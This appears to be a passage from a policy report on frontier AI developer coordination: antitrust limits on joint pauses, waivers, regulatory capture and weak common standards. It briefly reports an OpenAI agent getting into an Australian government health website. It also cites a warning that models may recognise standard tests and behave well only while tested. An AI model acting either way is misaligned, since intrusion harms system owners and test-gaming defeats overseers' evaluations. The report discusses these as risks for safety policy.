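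Even a good law could take effect too late, however. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Gan's baseline assumes, but does not forecast, that racing developers complete the whole takeoff period in that time. By contrast, the Accord's signatories are due to have auditors in place three months after signing.

A country's laws can also reach foreign companies that want to do business there. In November 2026 Australia's government announced plans to bind every frontier AI company that operates there, after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Companies would have to secure their models, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet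 defined which models the law will cover. Its leverage is limited because a developer could give up Australian customers more easily than American ones.

No American or Australian law would make a Chinese developer slow down in China. Meeting Anthropic's condition that several countries be involved would therefore still require an agreement between governments, which have barely started working on one. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would let each side warn the other, but not verify whether the other had stopped training.

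Within the United States, Congress could combine an agreement among developers with a law. Nuclear operators wrote and applied their own standards, knowing that the NRC could close a plant. Congress could likewise require every frontier developer to join the planned standards body and let that body write the technical rules, which could be revised faster than a statute. A regulator would supervise the body and could block the models of a developer that left or broke the rules. The AI companies' own plan lacks this kind of legal backing, which FINRA has. The arrangement would also give the largest developers a lot of power, because they would be writing rules for their smaller competitors.

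## Could a joint arrangement be illegal or do harm?

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to slow AI development looks a lot like that. American developers could face lawsuits over such an agreement even if it made everyone safer. A joint arrangement could also do harm without breaking any law, for instance if the largest developers wrote rules that smaller ones could not meet.

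### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*. Rivals may not fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A joint research laboratory, for example, may leave customers with fewer competing projects but a better product.

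Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of a deal between rivals to hold back their products. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, the developers would probably lose if a court treated the pause as a plain limit on output, however good their safety reasons were.

Courts sometimes weigh agreements between competitors case by case instead of condemning them outright. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 1984 Supreme Court case about college sport. The court weighed the colleges' television deal this way because teams have to agree on rules, such as the number of players, to have a match to sell, though the colleges still lost. AI developers could hardly argue that their product depends on an agreement, since they already sell it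 without one, but they could argue that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them outright.

### Three designs for a pause

The legal risk depends on how developers set up a joint pause. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which every company stops work when one model fails a test.

**Each company decides alone.** This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Rivals may watch and copy one another, since courts do not treat that alone as an agreement. So the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each developer holds back because it can see the other doing so, would probably be lawful. But it works only if developers can see each other's progress, and exchanging training plans or release dates could itself be illegal.

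**Each company contracts separately with one auditor.** The auditor tests every company's models, and each company promises the auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave little room for discretion. But company A would still stop work because company B's model failed, so a court could see the separate contracts as one agreement among rivals.

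**The companies sign a formal agreement.** This is the riskiest version, because competitors promise one another directly that they will hold back their products.

The features that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would want:

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each company must believe the others will stop | The rivals made an agreement |
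| Notice of failed tests | The others must know when to stop | They shared news about unreleased products |
| Verification | Nobody wants to stop alone | They checked that everyone was holding back |
| Penalties | Cheating must cost something | The agreement had binding terms |

Developers worried about lawsuits therefore have a reason to choose weak arrangements. The White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, carries much less legal risk than a joint pause.

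Companies that enter a joint arrangement risk being sued. Within ten days of Amodei's September essay, private plaintiffs filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) of coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). They allege harm to paying subscribers. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $15 each (invented figures), the companies would owe $450 million instead of $150 million. A company might also spend years in court even if it wins.

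### Why safety did not save the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

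This is awkward for AI developers because the case for a joint pause has the same form as the engineers' argument. Askell and colleagues argue that competition can push companies to cut spending on safety. But Congress wrote the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition produces better results, and Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry.

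Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of it would fall on people who never bought anything from an AI company. However, a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mostly one of scale. Developers might do better to argue that a pause is more limited than the engineers' ban, which was permanent and covered every job. A pause would start with a failed test and end once the developers had dealt with the danger.

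One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The expert thought that competition agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to do it, and that people with other political aims would soon demand the same treatment.

### Guidance, a waiver or a law

A lot of safety cooperation needs no new protection from antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Warnings about a flaw in a model are similar. A 1993 law also requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and lets participants limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict what companies sell, so it probably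 doesn't cover a pause.

| Remedy | Who can provide it | What it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Whatever cooperation they describe as acceptable | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | One plan that companies submit | Covers only that plan, and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Narrow waiver | Congress | Named activities, such as sharing warnings | May leave out limits on speed |
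| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Any pause the law requires | Congress must agree on when to require one |

Guidance would be the quickest remedy, but the old guidelines would not have helped much. Issued in 2000, they created a "safety zone" for rivals with a combined market share of 20% or less. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. A comprehensive arrangement among frontier developers would fail both tests, because it would cover most of the market and leave no comparable developer outside. Adding developers to a pause makes it safer but also makes it look more like a cartel.

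The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as advice on how companies should control their own AI, which is a different subject from what rivals may agree on.

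A waiver can go further, but only Congress can create a new exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their systems. It would protect warnings but not an agreement to slow down. A source quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill.

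Congress could amend the 1993 law to protect a pause as well. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests allowing limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if the process is open, temporary and subject to review. A law that required developers to stop at a set threshold would be simpler, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Do developers need a waiver?

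Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in public about whether developers need a government waiver for some safety discussions. Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this work to airlines cooperating on safety.

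The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which are fairly easy to justify. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on pace, and admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". In November OpenAI itself proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. If they promised one another to stay below those limits, Lehane's comparison with airlines would be much less convincing, because airlines don't agree to delay better planes.

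US enforcers were sceptical of an exemption but open to discussion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that a month earlier he had cited nearly weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition. A successful slowdown would make those releases less frequent.

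In the same week as Ferguson's warning, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

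Two former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate work on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws cover dangerous products. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption too, though many wanted guidance. These views don't settle whether a binding pause would be legal, and until a court or Congress does, a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against signing one.

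### Would the leaders write rules to shut out rivals?

Critics suspect the leading companies of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's established firms use regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. He calls the result "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. He wrote that his side believes AI is "too powerful to centralize".

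Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that if AI matters as much as its makers claim, its rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Andrew Ferguson described the companies' requests as "moat digging" and accused them of "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises. In METR's comparison, Cohere's safety policy had no capability thresholds or conditions for halting, so a strict common standard would require it to change more than most other developers.

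Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's point that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Kahn is not persuaded by Sacks, and points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

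Exempting small companies addresses part of the charge. A compulsory audit that cost $10 million would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million a year, but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August. An exemption would spare a small company this burden, but only until it grew large enough to threaten the leaders, which is when they would most like to hold it back.

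Size exemptions also do little to help large developers of open-weight models. Suppose the rules required every developer to monitor how people use its models and to withdraw a dangerous one. An open-weight developer could not comply, because it does not control the copies people have downloaded. The rule would have a real safety purpose but also remove some of the leaders' cheapest competitors, so its effect on competition would not prove the intent behind it.

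A rule that slows the leading developers may also protect them. The waiting period Amodei proposes would keep the gaps between developers roughly the same, so the company in front would be less likely to lose its lead. Thresholds could also protect leaders, according to AI Central, because a company that helps set one can influence when a rival's model may go on sale.

The best protection is to limit the leading developers' control over the rules. The private security industry's association gives companies only four of its 12 board seats, and a standards body for AI could do the same. It could also publish its reasons, let smaller developers appeal, and apply its strictest rules only to models with specific dangerous abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not decided who may join the body they are planning, so it is too early to tell whether it will have any of these protections.

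### A standard low enough for everyone

A joint arrangement that needs everyone's consent may end up with the standard its least willing member will accept. Suppose five developers are willing to test each new model for 12, 10, 8, 6 and 2 weeks before release. If all must agree, the common standard is two weeks. If a majority can decide, it is eight weeks, but the two developers that wanted shorter tests may leave.

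The climate negotiations described earlier had this problem. Canada and Japan stayed in the Kyoto Protocol only after other countries agreed to more generous accounting rules. The Responsible Care programme kept most large chemical companies together partly by letting each choose its own targets. The White House Accord brought in six competitors, including two whose leaders had opposed a stronger regulator, but it has no penalties.

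A joint arrangement that starts with weak standards can strengthen them later. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and three years later its members agreed to phase them out. AI developers could similarly set dates for tightening their standards and decide the details by majority vote. That would work best if the law required every frontier developer to belong, so that those who lost a vote could not leave. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, has standards that often go beyond the law, but members who left would still be subject to the government regulator.

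### One test with one blind spot

If every developer uses the same test, a danger that the test misses goes unnoticed everywhere. Suppose five models have the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it (an invented figure). If five separate tests fail independently of one another, the chances are:

| | One shared test | Five separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the danger | 10% | 0.001% |
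| At least one developer misses it | 10% | 41% |

Separate tests make it almost certain that somebody will notice. But they also make it more likely that at least one developer will release an unprotected model, which may be all that a person seeking help with a weapon needs. Developers could avoid both problems by using different tests and sharing the results, because the other four would then learn what any one of them discovered. The benefit would be smaller in practice than in the table, since developers read the same research and their tests probably share some blind spots.

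There is little direct evidence on how often different developers' tests miss the same danger, but Kaplan's findings suggest two ways it could happen. He warns that models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that learned to recognise a standard test could behave well only while taking it. His figures on perplexity also suggest that developers who share a limit could all be misled about which models are most capable.

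OpenAI and Anthropic tried a better design in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models. Felstead thinks such work can reveal dangers that one company would overlook. The exercise covered only already public models, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract antitrust scrutiny. A joint arrangement could require a common minimum test, so results are comparable, and a second test that each auditor designs and keeps secret from the developer.

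### When an agreement replaces stricter promises

A developer with a strict policy might relax it after signing a weaker agreement, since it could then say it met the industry standard. The agreement might still reduce total risk if it improved other developers' practices enough, but it could also end stricter practices that might have become the next common standard.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a partial example, because the company gave up its promise to pause and no joint agreement existed to replace that promise.

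Anthropic's later conduct suggests that the Accord did not displace its separate safety measures. The company promised to give independent evaluators access to its systems without waiting for its rivals, and two months after signing the Accord, it delayed training its next frontier model, although the Accord did not require the delay. This evidence is limited to one company over two months, and the Accord may be too weak to displace anything.

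Developers could reduce this risk by treating a common standard as a minimum and requiring members to keep any stricter promises they had already made, unless an independent body agreed to a change. But a member might then hesitate to promise anything new, because the promise would be hard to withdraw. A milder rule would require a company to give notice and publish its reasons before weakening its policy. Leaving members free to be stricter should also help with antitrust law, since Mondaq's analysis advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions.
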